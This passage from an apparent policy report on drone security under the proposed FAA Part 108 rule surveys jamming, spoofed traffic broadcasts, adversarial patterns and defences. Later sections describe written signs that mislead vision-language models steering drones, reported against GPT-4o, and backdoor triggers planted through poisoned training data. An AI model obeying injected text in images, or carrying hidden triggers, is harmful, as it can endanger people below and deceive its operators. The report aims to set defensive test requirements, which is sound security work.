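Part 108 would require operators to ensure robust communications coverage, particularly for lost-link cases, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Operators can use a coverage survey to find terrain that blocks the signal, but it won't reveal a jammer brought in later.

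A drone that loses its command link may hover, return home or land. An attacker can learn which it does from the manual or by watching a flight, and then choose where to start jamming. If the drone lands, a thief can jam it above an empty car park and take the parcel. If it hovers, it stays within the attacker's reach until the battery runs low. If it flies straight home at a preset height, the attacker knows its path and can put a GNSS spoofer beside that path.

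Intermittent jamming can be worse than a complete loss of the link. If a drone turns back whenever the link fails and resumes its delivery whenever the link returns, an attacker could switch a jammer on and off to keep it flying back and forth until its battery is too low to get home. Limiting how often the drone may resume would prevent this, but a laboratory would discover the problem only if its test included repeated losses.

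It is better to make the drone's predictable response safe than to make the response random, because other aircraft need to anticipate what the drone will do. The operator can load a diversion plan before takeoff that ends at a site strangers can't easily enter, and share the plan with the traffic service.

A drone that needs no further commands could also finish its delivery, which would remove much of the reason for jamming the link. But then nobody could call it back if a rescue helicopter arrived, so this is acceptable only if the drone can detect and avoid other aircraft by itself.

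### False and missing aircraft

Many drones would detect other aircraft mainly by receiving their radio broadcasts. Most airliners and many smaller aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that regularly broadcasts the aircraft's identity, altitude, velocity and satellite-derived position. "Electronic conspicuity" is the general term for such signals, including those from cheaper portable devices. The broadcasts carry no authentication, so a receiver cannot distinguish a real aircraft's report from a fake one sent from the ground.

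A false traffic broadcast can make a drone give way to an aircraft that doesn't exist. At best this delays a delivery, but the manoeuvre can also create a new danger. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) describes how airliners' collision-avoidance systems, while resolving two separate conflicts, can send one aircraft up and another down into each other's path. The survey extends this to drones, where an attacker could deliberately cause such a collision by tampering with traffic data.

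An aircraft missing from the drone's traffic data is more dangerous, because the drone may do nothing to avoid it. An attacker can hide an aircraft this way by jamming the drone's receiver, though hills, buildings and broken transmitters have the same effect.

#### Why the right-of-way proposal raises the stakes

Today's right-of-way rules depend largely on how well each aircraft can manoeuvre. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened comments on Part 108, explains that drones would have the right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. A drone would have to yield to a crewed aircraft that was broadcasting through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative, that was taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, that was in Class B or C airspace (around busier airports), or that was over the most densely populated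 areas. The proposal would require drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B or C airspace and over those densely populated areas.

Suppose a crop-spraying plane with its ADS-B transmitter on and a drone are 2 kilometres apart and flying directly toward each other, the plane at 100 knots and the drone at 10 metres per second. The drone has to yield because the plane is broadcasting, but somebody has jammed the drone's receiver, so its software gets no signal and keeps the drone on course. They will meet in about 33 seconds.

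The pilot of a crewed aircraft is unlikely to prevent a collision. Part 108 would prohibit drones from transmitting ADS-B Out, which commenters called a "one-way visibility gap", according to DLA Piper. Drones are also hard to spot by eye. AOPA (2025), the main US association of private pilots and aircraft owners, cites a study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University that modelled aircraft flying at 60 to 160 knots. The probability of spotting a small drone was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones like those hobbyists fly.

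AOPA objects to basing the right of way on equipment at all. It argues that ADS-B sometimes fails and is less reliable at low altitude, that many crewed aircraft fly below 500 feet, and that drones are usually more manoeuvrable. It wants drones to detect and avoid all crewed aircraft in all airspace, and the newcomers to bear the cost. ALPA, the airline pilots' union, also opposes the change, according to Flying's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal*.

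The industry's case is partly about weight and cost. AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking* reports that Wing, a drone delivery company, says even the limited requirement to detect silent aircraft is "not supported by evidence" and would burden small drones and restrict flights in cities. AUVSI, the drone makers' association, calls ADS-B-derived signals the most mature and immediately deployable basis for avoiding collisions. But Amazon, whose delivery drones have detected and avoided crewed aircraft, told the FAA that conspicuity devices will fail "even when properly installed" and that drones need several layers of protection.

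The two sides mostly argue about accidents and equipment failures. Deliberate attacks strengthen AOPA's case, because a record of safe flights is weak evidence of how often someone would hide an aircraft on purpose. Wing's point about weight still matters for a drone that can barely lift its parcel, and a standard could allow such drones to use ground-based radar instead. CSIS suggests requiring independent detection wherever drones are reasonably likely to meet silent aircraft. That is a better criterion than population density, which measures how many people are under the drone rather than the air traffic around it.

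#### Evidence from airliners

The best evidence on false aircraft comes from TCAS, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. TCAS is harder to deceive than an ADS-B receiver because it sends queries and calculates the distance to another aircraft from how long the reply takes. *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) reports the first working radio attacks on TCAS, carried out in a laboratory on a certified system with hardware costing about $10,000. The researchers could make an aircraft on a collision course appear from up to 4.2 kilometres away, and the system took up to 20 seconds to issue an instruction to the pilots. In another attack, they switched those instructions off.

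The laboratory had no other devices on the same frequency. Outside the laboratory, the attacker would have to filter out other aircraft's signals, transmit with much more power and know precisely where the target was.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, listed both weaknesses in a January 2025 advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*. Newer equipment fully fixes the weakness that lets an attacker disable the instructions, but no mitigation was available for the one that allows false aircraft. CISA judged that both attacks needed very specific conditions and were unlikely outside a laboratory, and it knew of no public exploitation.

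Less than six weeks later, on 1 March 2025, ten aircraft near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received TCAS alerts over about three hours. Eight crews reported instructions to manoeuvre, but no pilot saw another aircraft. In *Unknown Target*, Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026) analysed the public flight data and concluded that the alerts were consistent with a deliberate attack from a ground transmitter. They reproduced part of the effect in a shielded enclosure, making a false aircraft appear 1.9 kilometres closer than the transmitter. But they cite a letter in which a House of Representatives committee said that the FAA had traced the interference to the Secret Service's counter-drone equipment.

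The two accounts are physically compatible, since counter-drone equipment is itself a transmitter on the ground. If the FAA is right, nobody was attacking the airliners, and the incident is weak evidence of what criminals can do. It still suggests that transmissions can cause false alerts outside a laboratory. A delivery drone is at least as likely as an airliner to pass near such equipment.

#### How far this carries over to drones

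Small drones typically don't carry TCAS, so neither the laboratory attacks nor the Washington incident shows how a drone would respond. A drone that only listens to broadcasts is in one respect an easier target, since it can't check the reported distance against the timing of a reply. Earlier attacks on TCAS failed because that timing was hard to fake.

Drones also lack a pilot who can doubt an alert. In *Safety vs. Security* (2019), 30 Airbus A320 pilots flew simulated flights with attacks on TCAS and two other safety systems, and in 38% of cases they switched off the system under attack. Switching it off stops further false alerts but also removes protection against real aircraft. A drone's software would have to make this choice automatically, probably without a person checking it.

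Small drones also differ from airliners in the manoeuvres they can use to avoid a collision. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) simulated attacks on ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS. The attacks caused false alerts in 44% of cases, and in 79% at lower altitudes, with an average altitude deviation of 590 feet. Part 108 would keep drones at or below 400 feet, so a drone could not descend that far without hitting the ground. Its avoidance system will often have to make it turn or stop instead, and a false aircraft signal may divert it sideways over people.

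#### What to require

Retrofitting authentication to TCAS or ADS-B would be slow because old and new equipment have to work together. Longo and colleagues explain that an attacker could imitate an older aircraft that lacks authentication. They prefer checks that each aircraft can make by itself, such as comparing a reported altitude with the vertical angle from which the signal arrives, or a reported approach with the shift in the signal's frequency. A ground transmitter imitating an aircraft overhead would usually fail the first check. Small drones may not have room for the necessary antennas, though, so committees should find out how much the equipment weighs before requiring these checks.

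Portable conspicuity devices are a better opportunity, because the FAA has not yet settled on a standard for them. In a January 2026 notice, the FAA asked seven questions about them, including whether they should warn the pilot when they stop working and whether they can provide anonymity, but none about authentication or spoofing. Authentication would prove that a registered device sent a report. This would prevent someone without such a device from faking 50 aircraft, although a registered device could still report a wrong position.

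A drone should not ignore suspicious reports, since one may come from a helicopter with a faulty transmitter. The standard could require the drone to give way to doubtful aircraft while staying inside its approved corridor and within reach of a prepared landing site. The laboratory should run three tests: false aircraft alone, a real aircraft whose signal is missing, and a false aircraft that pushes the drone toward a real one. To pass the second test, the drone needs a camera, radar or another source that doesn't depend on the broadcast.

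#### Remote ID

Drones broadcast their identity, position, velocity and altitude through Remote ID, which Sharifi and colleagues call "highly unsecured". An attacker could fake these broadcasts to make an innocent operator appear to be flying over a prison, or to make drones appear where there are none.

The danger to people in the air depends on who uses the data. A false Remote ID report that reaches only the police wastes their time. If a traffic service or another drone uses the report to keep aircraft apart, aircraft may manoeuvre to avoid a drone that does not exist, and the entry for false aircraft should cover the attack.

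### One traffic service, many drones

The traffic-management services that Part 146 would regulate collect Remote ID and airspace data and share them with one another. They are useful because one service can coordinate hundreds of drones, but this also means that an attacker who controls a service can misdirect that many.

Suppose 200 drones over a city get their routes from one provider, and an attacker logs in with a stolen staff password. The attacker could mark several corridors as closed, which would crowd the drones into the few that remain. They could also delete a flight from the shared plan, causing the service to assign the same airspace to a second drone. Authentication on the drones would not help, because every message would carry the provider's valid signature. Unlike someone with a jammer, the attacker wouldn't need to be near the city.

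Using a second provider may not help much either, because providers exchange data and a false flight plan entered at one could spread to drones that use another. Air traffic controllers are a poor safeguard too. In an analysis quoted by General Aviation News (2025), the Experimental Aircraft Association describes traffic management as "strictly a drone-to-drone service" that is not currently compatible with controllers' technology.

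Ordinary cybersecurity standards cover stolen passwords well. Proposed section 146.325, as quoted by Mondaq, would require providers to report unauthorized access even if it hadn't affected the accuracy of their service. Those reports would help investigators, but drones already in the air need protection within seconds.

Some of that protection has to be on the drone, which can store a map of terrain, obstacles and its approved area before takeoff and refuse any route that would hit something or leave that area. This doesn't help if the service sends two drones into the same permitted airspace, so they also need a way to detect each other directly. To test this, the laboratory should act as the compromised provider, with valid keys, and send the most harmful routes it can find.

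The standard should also cover service outages. Longo and colleagues cite the 2023 failure of the UK's air traffic system as an example of how much damage even a short disruption can do. If 200 drones all respond to an outage by flying to the same depot, the failsafe creates a traffic problem. The operator needs enough landing sites for the whole fleet, and the test should simulate all the drones using them at once.

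### Software, updates and suppliers

An attacker who changes a drone's software can disable every other defence on it. Signed updates are the standard protection. The manufacturer signs each update with a private key, and the drone checks the signature with the matching public key before installing it. The check fails if someone altered the update on the way.

A drone should refuse to go back to software versions that the manufacturer has withdrawn, even if their signatures are valid. Otherwise, an attacker could install an old version with a known flaw. A laboratory can easily test how the drone handles updates by offering it an unsigned update, an altered one and an outdated one. The drone should refuse all three and still be able to fly.

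A malicious update with a genuine signature is harder to defend against. An attacker could produce one by stealing the key or by tampering with the software before the manufacturer signs it. Poisoned training data can enter a learned model in the same way. An operator with 1,000 drones can limit the damage by updating ten of them first and watching how they fly. This helps against updates that cause trouble immediately, but not against code set to activate on a certain date. A small, separate safety controller that the same update cannot change gives better protection, but it adds weight and another component to maintain.

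A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the software components in a drone and their versions. It lets the manufacturer quickly find out which drones contain a newly discovered flaw, though it doesn't stop an attack. For example, the attack in the TCAS advisory that disables avoidance instructions works only with transponders built to older standards, so an airline has to know which transponders it has before it can tell which aircraft need an upgrade. Drone inventories should also list hardware and learned models.

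These measures are common in ordinary cybersecurity, so a drone standard can mostly refer to existing documents for them. But it needs its own rules for when an update may be installed (never in flight, for example) and for repeating flight tests when an update changes navigation, perception or a failsafe.

#### Proven flaws and foreign origin

US policy also treats a drone's country of origin as a security question. On 21 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment, asked for comments on whether to stop the import and marketing of certain foreign-made drones and components that it had previously authorised. *FCC proposes revocation of certain UAS authorizations* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the proposal concerns "military-grade" products on the FCC's Covered List of equipment considered a national security risk. The definition includes drones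 with thermal cameras, so it could cover a small drone used to search for missing hikers. The FCC had already stopped authorising many new products on the list. Part 108 would also require an agreement between the United States and the drone's country of origin, a requirement that critics call a backdoor ban on Chinese drones.

The FCC cites national security risk as its reason, and Harrison's account of the proposal mentions no specific flaw. Rodday and colleagues, by contrast, showed that an attack through a weak Wi-Fi link worked, and a laboratory can check whether a later model has the same weakness.

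The concern about origin is still reasonable, because a government could order a manufacturer to send out a malicious update. The update would carry a genuine signature, and no test of today's software can rule it out. But someone who stole a domestic manufacturer's signing key could send the same update, so a ban on foreign drones removes only part of the risk. The FCC's proposal would also let owners keep flying the drones they already have. Those drones will still need security updates, which a manufacturer that can no longer sell in the United States may have less reason to provide.

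A standard should therefore require laboratories to apply the same tests to every drone, regardless of its country of origin. An American drone that installs an unsigned update should fail. Buyers can separately exclude a country's products if they don't trust its government.

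## Attacks on cameras, obstacle avoidance and learned decision-making

Someone can cause a drone to land on a pond cover by laying a printed sheet there, even if the drone rejects every unsigned update and unauthenticated command. Keys and passwords cannot prevent this because the error arises in the learned model, which has to process images of whatever is in front of the drone, including objects that strangers put there.

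### Making a pattern work from a moving camera

To fool a model on one fixed photograph, an attacker can calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the model's output, make the most damaging changes and repeat. But a drone will never take exactly that photograph. It sees the sheet from changing heights and angles and in changing light, so the attacker looks for a pattern that works on average across many simulated views:

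best pattern = the A that minimises the average of L(T(A)) over the views T

Here A is the pattern, T is a change of viewpoint, distance or lighting, and L is a score that is low when the model makes the error the attacker wants. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used it in *FlyTrap* to design patterned umbrellas that mislead drones following a person. They varied the camera angle by up to 5 degrees each way and the umbrella's rotation by up to 20 degrees, along with brightness, contrast and colour.

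A pattern that has to work from many views is less effective from any one of them than a pattern made for that view. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, measured this with signs meant to misdirect a drone choosing a roof to land on. Signs tailored to single images succeeded 84% of the time on those images but 48% of the time on new ones. For signs designed to work across many images, the figures were 73% and 71%. A laboratory that reuses a pattern made for one view may therefore underestimate the danger.

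Altitude weakens a pattern because the camera records less of its detail. An object of size s at distance d spans

pixels = f × s / d

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, a sheet 1 metre wide spans 100 pixels from 10 metres away but only 25 from 40 metres, where any detail finer than about 4 centimetres is lost. Motion blurs the image too: a drone flying at 10 metres per second moves 10 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. Sunlight, shadows and the camera's automatic exposure all shift the colours.

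By contrast, Sharifi and colleagues write that motion blur and perspective distortion make physical attacks more effective. That could be true if blur degrades the image of a real object more than that of a bold pattern. Tests should therefore include a moving drone, because motion may not help the defender. Altitude protects a cruising drone much better than a landing one, because the pattern becomes sharper as the drone descends.

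### Object detection

A detector finds people, vehicles and obstacles in an image. A pattern can make it report something that isn't there or miss something that is, and a miss is usually worse for a landing drone. Sharifi and colleagues cite printed patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time when their designers allowed for altitude, angle and lighting. They also cite Du and others, who demonstrated physical attacks on detectors for aerial images.

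Such percentages typically describe a model's errors on images, and the survey criticises researchers for rarely studying how those errors affect the flight. Suppose a drone cancels its landing if its detector finds a person in any of ten frames, and a patch hides the person in 80% of frames. If the frames were independent, the patch would hide the person in all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). But successive frames show the same patch from nearly the same place, so the true figure could be close to 80%. The published results are good evidence that detectors make these errors, but much weaker evidence that drones would hurt anyone because of them.

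### Target tracking

The evidence on tracking is better because Xie and colleagues flew unmodified commercial drones. Police departments, film crews and hobbyists use drones that follow a chosen person at a set distance. Many of these drones estimate distance from the size of the box that the tracking model draws around the person. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer until the box returns to its original size.

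The attacker opens an umbrella toward the drone, and the printed pattern makes the model draw its box around a small part of it. If the person is h metres tall and the drone starts d₀ metres away, a box around a part c metres long draws the drone in to

d = d₀ × c / h

If the person is 1.7 metres tall, the drone is 12 metres away and the part is half a metre long, d is about 3.5 metres. To bring the drone closer than that, the pattern has to make the model choose smaller and smaller parts as the drone approaches. Xie and colleagues optimized some of their patterns to do this.

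They flew each of three commercial drones ten times, without knowing how its tracking software worked.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 metres | Came within 6 metres | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | 6 flights | 3 flights | None |
| DJI Neo | About 2 metres | Started closer | Started closer | 6 flights |
| HoverAir | About 2 metres | Started closer | Started closer | 8 flights |

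The 9-metre distance is the reach of a net gun, which the team used to capture the Mini 4 Pro in one demonstration. They suspect that this drone has a check on its tracking that the two lighter drones lack. Ten flights without a crash are too few to show that the attack cannot crash it, since a drone that crashed in a quarter of such attacks would have about a 6% chance of surviving all ten.

Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern looks roughly like a standing person, which may be why it fooled models it was not designed for. Xie and colleagues also report 100% success against models they knew completely, but in those trials an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand until the box regained its original size. These trials started 6 to 12 metres away, so some began within net-gun range. The flights are therefore the better guide for a standard, despite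 their lower success rates.

### Depth cameras and lidar

Drones that avoid obstacles often carry a stereo camera, whose two lenses see the same object in slightly different positions. The software matches the two views and calculates

depth = f × b / shift

where b is the distance between the lenses and the shift is the difference in position, in pixels. If the software matches two things that aren't the same object, the shift is wrong and an obstacle appears where there is none.

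*DoubleStar* (2021) caused such false matches by shining two beams of light at the camera. In tests on a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 in flight, the beams made the drone brake and hover from 7 metres away while the pilot was still pushing the throttle forward. When the drone was following a person in a mode that steers around obstacles, the false obstacles made it drift in another direction. The attack worked from up to 15 metres away at night and 7 metres by day. The researchers tried each light pattern only three times per experiment, so the results are better evidence of the attack's range than of its reliability.

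The attack also worked in snow, rain and a 20 mph wind, but the drone in those trials flew at 1 metre per second, 2 to 3 metres above the ground. At that speed it takes seven seconds to cover the 7-metre daytime range, while a drone cruising at 10 metres per second takes less than one. Strong daylight, speed and height could each make the attack fail. It therefore mainly threatens drones that are hovering or landing, and a committee should have the test repeated on a current model before relying on these ranges.

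Lidar measures how long a laser pulse takes to return, so an attacker can send back false pulses or place an object whose shape misleads the software. Burbano and colleagues cite both kinds of attack, but in work on road vehicles. According to Sharifi and colleagues, a specially shaped object can mislead a camera and a lidar at the same time. The evidence for drones is indirect because they view such objects from above and have much less room for a powerful lidar.

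### Flight policies trained by reinforcement learning

Some experimental drones use a learned policy that chooses speed and direction from sensor readings. Jung and colleagues found in simulation that a false satellite position can cause such a policy to fly the drone into an obstacle. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) describes an automated search for spoofing that does harm but that the position filter does not detect.

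An attacker who knows the policy can calculate which small change in its inputs would do the most damage. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) simulates such attacks. It suggests that an attacker could reconstruct the policy by imitating the drone's behavior, using position and velocity data from unencrypted ADS-B broadcasts. Part 108 would bar drones from transmitting ADS-B Out, but Remote ID broadcasts contain the same kind of data.

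These simulations change the numbers the policy receives, which nobody can do directly from the ground. A real attacker would have to use a false satellite signal, a pattern or a beam of light, and could produce only some of the changes the simulation allows. The results are useful for comparing policies but poor evidence that an attack is feasible.

*ASGARD* (2026) deals with attacks that alter the policy's commands before the drone carries them out. An attacker normally needs access to the drone's software or wiring to do this, so the usual protections against break-ins help against these attacks.

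The choice of hazard matters for all these attacks. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), the policies could still reach their destination under attack, but their distance from obstacles changed. A test that counted only completed missions would not have detected the attack, so the entry should set a minimum distance from obstacles.

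### Drones that obey signs

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers have begun using such models to make high-level decisions for drones, such as where to make an emergency landing, while an ordinary autopilot controls the flight. Because these models also process text that appears in images, an attacker can try to influence their decisions by placing a sign with written instructions in the camera's view.

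Burbano and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. The attacker could query the model and knew the drone's task and standing instructions, but did not know how the model worked internally. In the landing task, the drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker put a sign on the crowded roof.

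| Test | Platform | Success with GPT-4o | Success with InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | New simulated images | 71% | 52% |
| Identifying a police car | New simulated images | 91% | 67% |
| Stopping for an obstacle, sign on the obstacle | Images from a real ground robot | 88% | 54% |
| Stopping for an obstacle, sign at the side | Images from a real ground robot | 93% | 42% |

Without a sign, GPT-4o made the attacker's chosen error in none of the simulated images and about 4% of the robot's images. InternVL made it in 15% to 22% of images, so the signs caused a smaller share of its failures.

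The team also tested the landing task in a flight simulator, where the drone's movements changed what it saw next. The dangerous roof was covered in debris. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but a sign diverted it to the dangerous one in 92% of runs. Nobody flew a real drone in these experiments, so the evidence level for drones is simulation.

In the ground robot test, GPT-4o correctly described the risk of a collision but still treated the sign as a reason to proceed. Burbano and colleagues suggest that their signs transferred better to GPT-4o than to InternVL because GPT-4o reads text better, so better reading may make a model easier to attack. Signs in Spanish and Chinese also worked, so bystanders may not understand what a sign is for. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and these rates may not hold for newer models, but a manufacturer shouldn't assume that a more capable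 model is safer.

A drone could be made to ignore text, or to obey it only from an authenticated source, but Burbano and colleagues say this works only in restricted settings. A drone at a disaster site may need to understand a stranger's sign warning it not to land. One compromise is to let signs make the drone more cautious but never less. A stranger could then turn it away from a safe roof, which is a nuisance, but couldn't make it land on people.

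### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker can also plant an error before the drone is built by adding altered examples to the training data. The model then behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a particular object. *StepTrigger* (2026), a study of legged robots, notes that ordinary validation may miss such an attack because the model performs well when the trigger is absent.

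A trigger seen by a moving camera faces the same difficulties as any other pattern. In *Detector Collapse* (2024), researchers photographed triggers from 1 to 5 metres away and at angles from 15 to 165 degrees. Fixed patterns became much less effective as angle and distance changed, so the team trained the model to respond to the general features of a basketball and used a real ball as the trigger. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) likewise uses everyday objects as triggers, against driving models. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), triggers that are harder to notice tend to fail more easily when the image changes, which helps the defender somewhat.

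Triggers can also be combined. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), researchers trained a robot-control model to fail only when the robot starts in a certain pose and its camera images also contain a nearly invisible pattern. A laboratory that tested such a model on thousands of suspicious images would miss the failure if the robot always started in its usual pose.

None of these experiments involved a flying drone. Flight tests may exist elsewhere, but until a committee finds one, it should record hidden triggers as demonstrated only on images and ground robots. Attackers could plant triggers in the data that manufacturers buy or the models they download from others. In fleets that keep learning in service, a compromised drone could also send poisoned updates to a shared model. IEEE AESS, an engineering society for aerospace electronics, treated this as an open problem in 2026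 and offered up to $25,000 for each solution it chose to fund.

### Entries for a standard

The functions need separate entries because they fail in different ways. The limits below are illustrative.

| Function | What the attacker may use | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a landing place | Printed patterns and text up to 2 metres across | The drone lands outside a prepared site or within 5 metres of a person |
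| Following a person | Anything that person can carry | The drone closes to less than half the distance its user set |
| Avoiding obstacles | Lights on the ground, and objects up to 1 metre across | The drone hits something, or cannot leave the spot for 30 seconds |
| Flying by a learned policy | Any false input that the other entries allow | The drone comes within 2 metres of an obstacle |

Patterns and text belong in one entry because both enter through the camera and cause the same hazard, and because a manufacturer may add a vision-language model in an update.

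Hidden triggers don't fit the table, because a laboratory can't search for a trigger it knows nothing about. The standard can instead require manufacturers to record where their data and models came from and to limit the harm any model output can do.

### How well the defences work

#### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, the manufacturer attacks its own model during training and corrects the resulting errors. This takes much longer than ordinary training and can reduce accuracy on normal images. Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems* that the benefit of adversarial training drops significantly when engineers quantize the model from 32 bits to 8, which is another reason to test the version installed on the drone.

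The results for learned policies are mixed. In *Meta Policy Switching*, adversarial training made the number of conflicts with obstacles more consistent but the routes less efficient. *ASGARD* cites work in which further training on attacks reduced their success but did not eliminate it. More encouragingly, the curriculum study's policy, trained only on artificial disturbances, kept a steadier distance from obstacles under a spoofing attack that was not in its training.

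Software can also try to clean an image before the model processes it. Savva and colleagues made one such method up to 60 times faster and raised a classifier's accuracy under strong adaptive attacks from 55.7% to 74.3%, but the classifier still misclassified about a quarter of the attacked images. Sharifi and colleagues cite another method that finds and paints over patches, cutting attack success by about 30%. With that reduction, a patch that had worked 80% of the time would still work at least half the time.

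#### Certified bounds

A certified defence guarantees that no patch below a certain size can change the model's answer. One method divides the image into strips, has the model classify each strip separately, and takes a vote. If a patch can touch at most m strips, it can take m votes from the leading answer and give them to another, so the answer is safe if

lead > 2m

This guarantee covers patterns that nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot do, but it weakens as the drone descends. Suppose a camera with a 60-degree field of view looks straight down at a sheet 1 metre wide, and the software uses 100 strips. From 10 metres up, the sheet touches about 10 strips, so it cannot change an answer that leads by more than 20 votes. From 2 metres up, it touches about 44 strips, so the lead must exceed 88 votes. The drone should choose its landing place while it is still high enough for the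 guarantee to be useful, and use other sensors to check for people below as it descends.

Xie and colleagues knew of no certified defence for trackers, because existing methods mainly protect models that classify images. Manufacturers could not yet meet a standard that required a certified defence for every function.

#### Comparing sensors and frames

A second sensor helps only if it measures something relevant to the decision that the attacker hasn't falsified. A range finder can detect debris on a roof regardless of any sign placed there. It helps little with the pond cover, which may be as flat as a lawn.

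Savva and colleagues combined an ordinary camera with an infrared one. With random noise added to the images, their detector scored 20.9% on a standard accuracy measure using both cameras and 16.2% using the ordinary camera alone. This is evidence about worn or dirty sensors but very little evidence about attacks, because an attacker would choose the worst input and might make a pattern that also shows up in infrared.

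Software can also check whether detections are consistent over time. Xie and colleagues tested their umbrella patterns against PercepGuard, which checks whether a tracked box has the shape and movement of a pedestrian. It raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases at first, but in only 2.8% after they redesigned the patterns to evade it. Another defence, VOGUES, compares the tracker's output with that of a second detector and an estimate of the person's pose. It raised alarms for 52.4% of the redesigned attacks and for 66.3% of cases with an ordinary umbrella. Making it less sensitive to stop the false alarms on rainy days would cause it to miss more attacks.

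#### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance limits what the drone will do if its learned model is wrong. AIAA's *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American aerospace engineers' society, describes it as monitoring an advanced controller and intervening when its behaviour leaves set bounds. The monitor and the backup controller are simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets out an architecture for this as an alternative to proving the complex function safe at the design stage. That suits learned models, which engineers can't check line by line. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies an earlier version of the standard to such models.

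The monitor has to act early enough for the backup controller to succeed. To stop before an obstacle, it must take over at a distance of at least

v × t + v² / (2a) + e

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, a the braking deceleration and e the error in the measured distance. At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, braking at 4 metres per second squared and an error of 2 metres, this comes to 17.5 metres. The drone in the *DoubleStar* tests could sense obstacles only up to about 16 metres away. With the same brakes and reaction time, it would have to fly no faster than about 9.4 metres per second.

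The approach works best for hazards that can be defined by a simple rule, such as flying too close, flying too fast or leaving an approved area. A minimum distance enforced with a range finder could have kept the two light drones from hitting the umbrella, whatever their trackers reported. It would have kept the Mini 4 Pro out of net-gun range only if the minimum was more than 9 metres. No simple rule distinguishes a lawn from a pond cover. The manufacturer could allow landings only at surveyed sites, which would solve this problem for routine deliveries but not for emergency landings elsewhere.

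The monitor also needs trustworthy inputs. The same sheet may fool both the monitor and the main controller if they share a camera and model. If the monitor uses a stereo camera, false obstacles can make it intervene repeatedly and hold the drone in place. A standard that accepts runtime assurance should require at least one independent sensor for the monitor, and the laboratory should attack the monitor as well as the model.

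An FAA engineer co-wrote the paper in which Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explained the thinking behind the current version of F3269. That shows interest within the agency, but a manufacturer would still have to confirm that the FAA accepts the standard as a means of compliance for its particular drone.

### Would anyone bother when jamming is cheaper?

Sharifi and colleagues note that GPS jammers are inexpensive and easy to buy online. A jammer works on drones of every make, while a pattern has to suit the model it is meant to fool. An attacker who only wants to bring a drone down, and doesn't care where it lands, will probably choose the jammer, which is a good reason to deal with jamming first.

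It is a much weaker reason to leave out patterns and signs. Most of the work in making a pattern is designing it, and anyone can then print a copy. Signs can take even less work. Burbano and colleagues' black-and-white signs, which used well-chosen words but no colour optimization, succeeded on 25.5% of the landing images with GPT-4o and 58.8% with InternVL. Patterns and signs also give off no radio signal for investigators to trace. When Xie and colleagues surveyed 200 people about their umbrella pattern, only 5.9% found it suspicious.

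The attacks also have different effects. Jamming triggers a failsafe that the manufacturer chose, while a sign can direct a drone to a particular roof and an umbrella can bring it within reach of the person it is following.

Protecting drones against jamming will make their cameras a more attractive target, because a drone that cannot use GNSS will often land by camera. A committee that requires drones to withstand jamming should therefore adopt the entry for landing patterns at the same time.

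## Scoring feasibility and choosing which attacks to require protection against

A drone that could withstand every attack in the literature would probably be too heavy to carry a parcel. A committee therefore has to decide which attacks matter for which flights, and justify its list to manufacturers who want fewer requirements and residents who want more. Engineers who evaluate the security of smart cards and cars have a similar problem. They score how much effort an attack takes, then weigh that score against the harm the attack could do.

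### Points for effort

The attack-potential method appears in ISO/IEC 18045, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The evaluator gives points for what an attacker needs under five headings and adds them up, with a low total meaning an easy attack.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find, develop and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
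| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is information a company shares under a non-disclosure agreement. An attacker can buy specialised equipment without much trouble, while bespoke equipment may be very expensive or have to be custom-made. The factors can partly replace one another, since an expert may need less time and a good tool may make expertise unnecessary.

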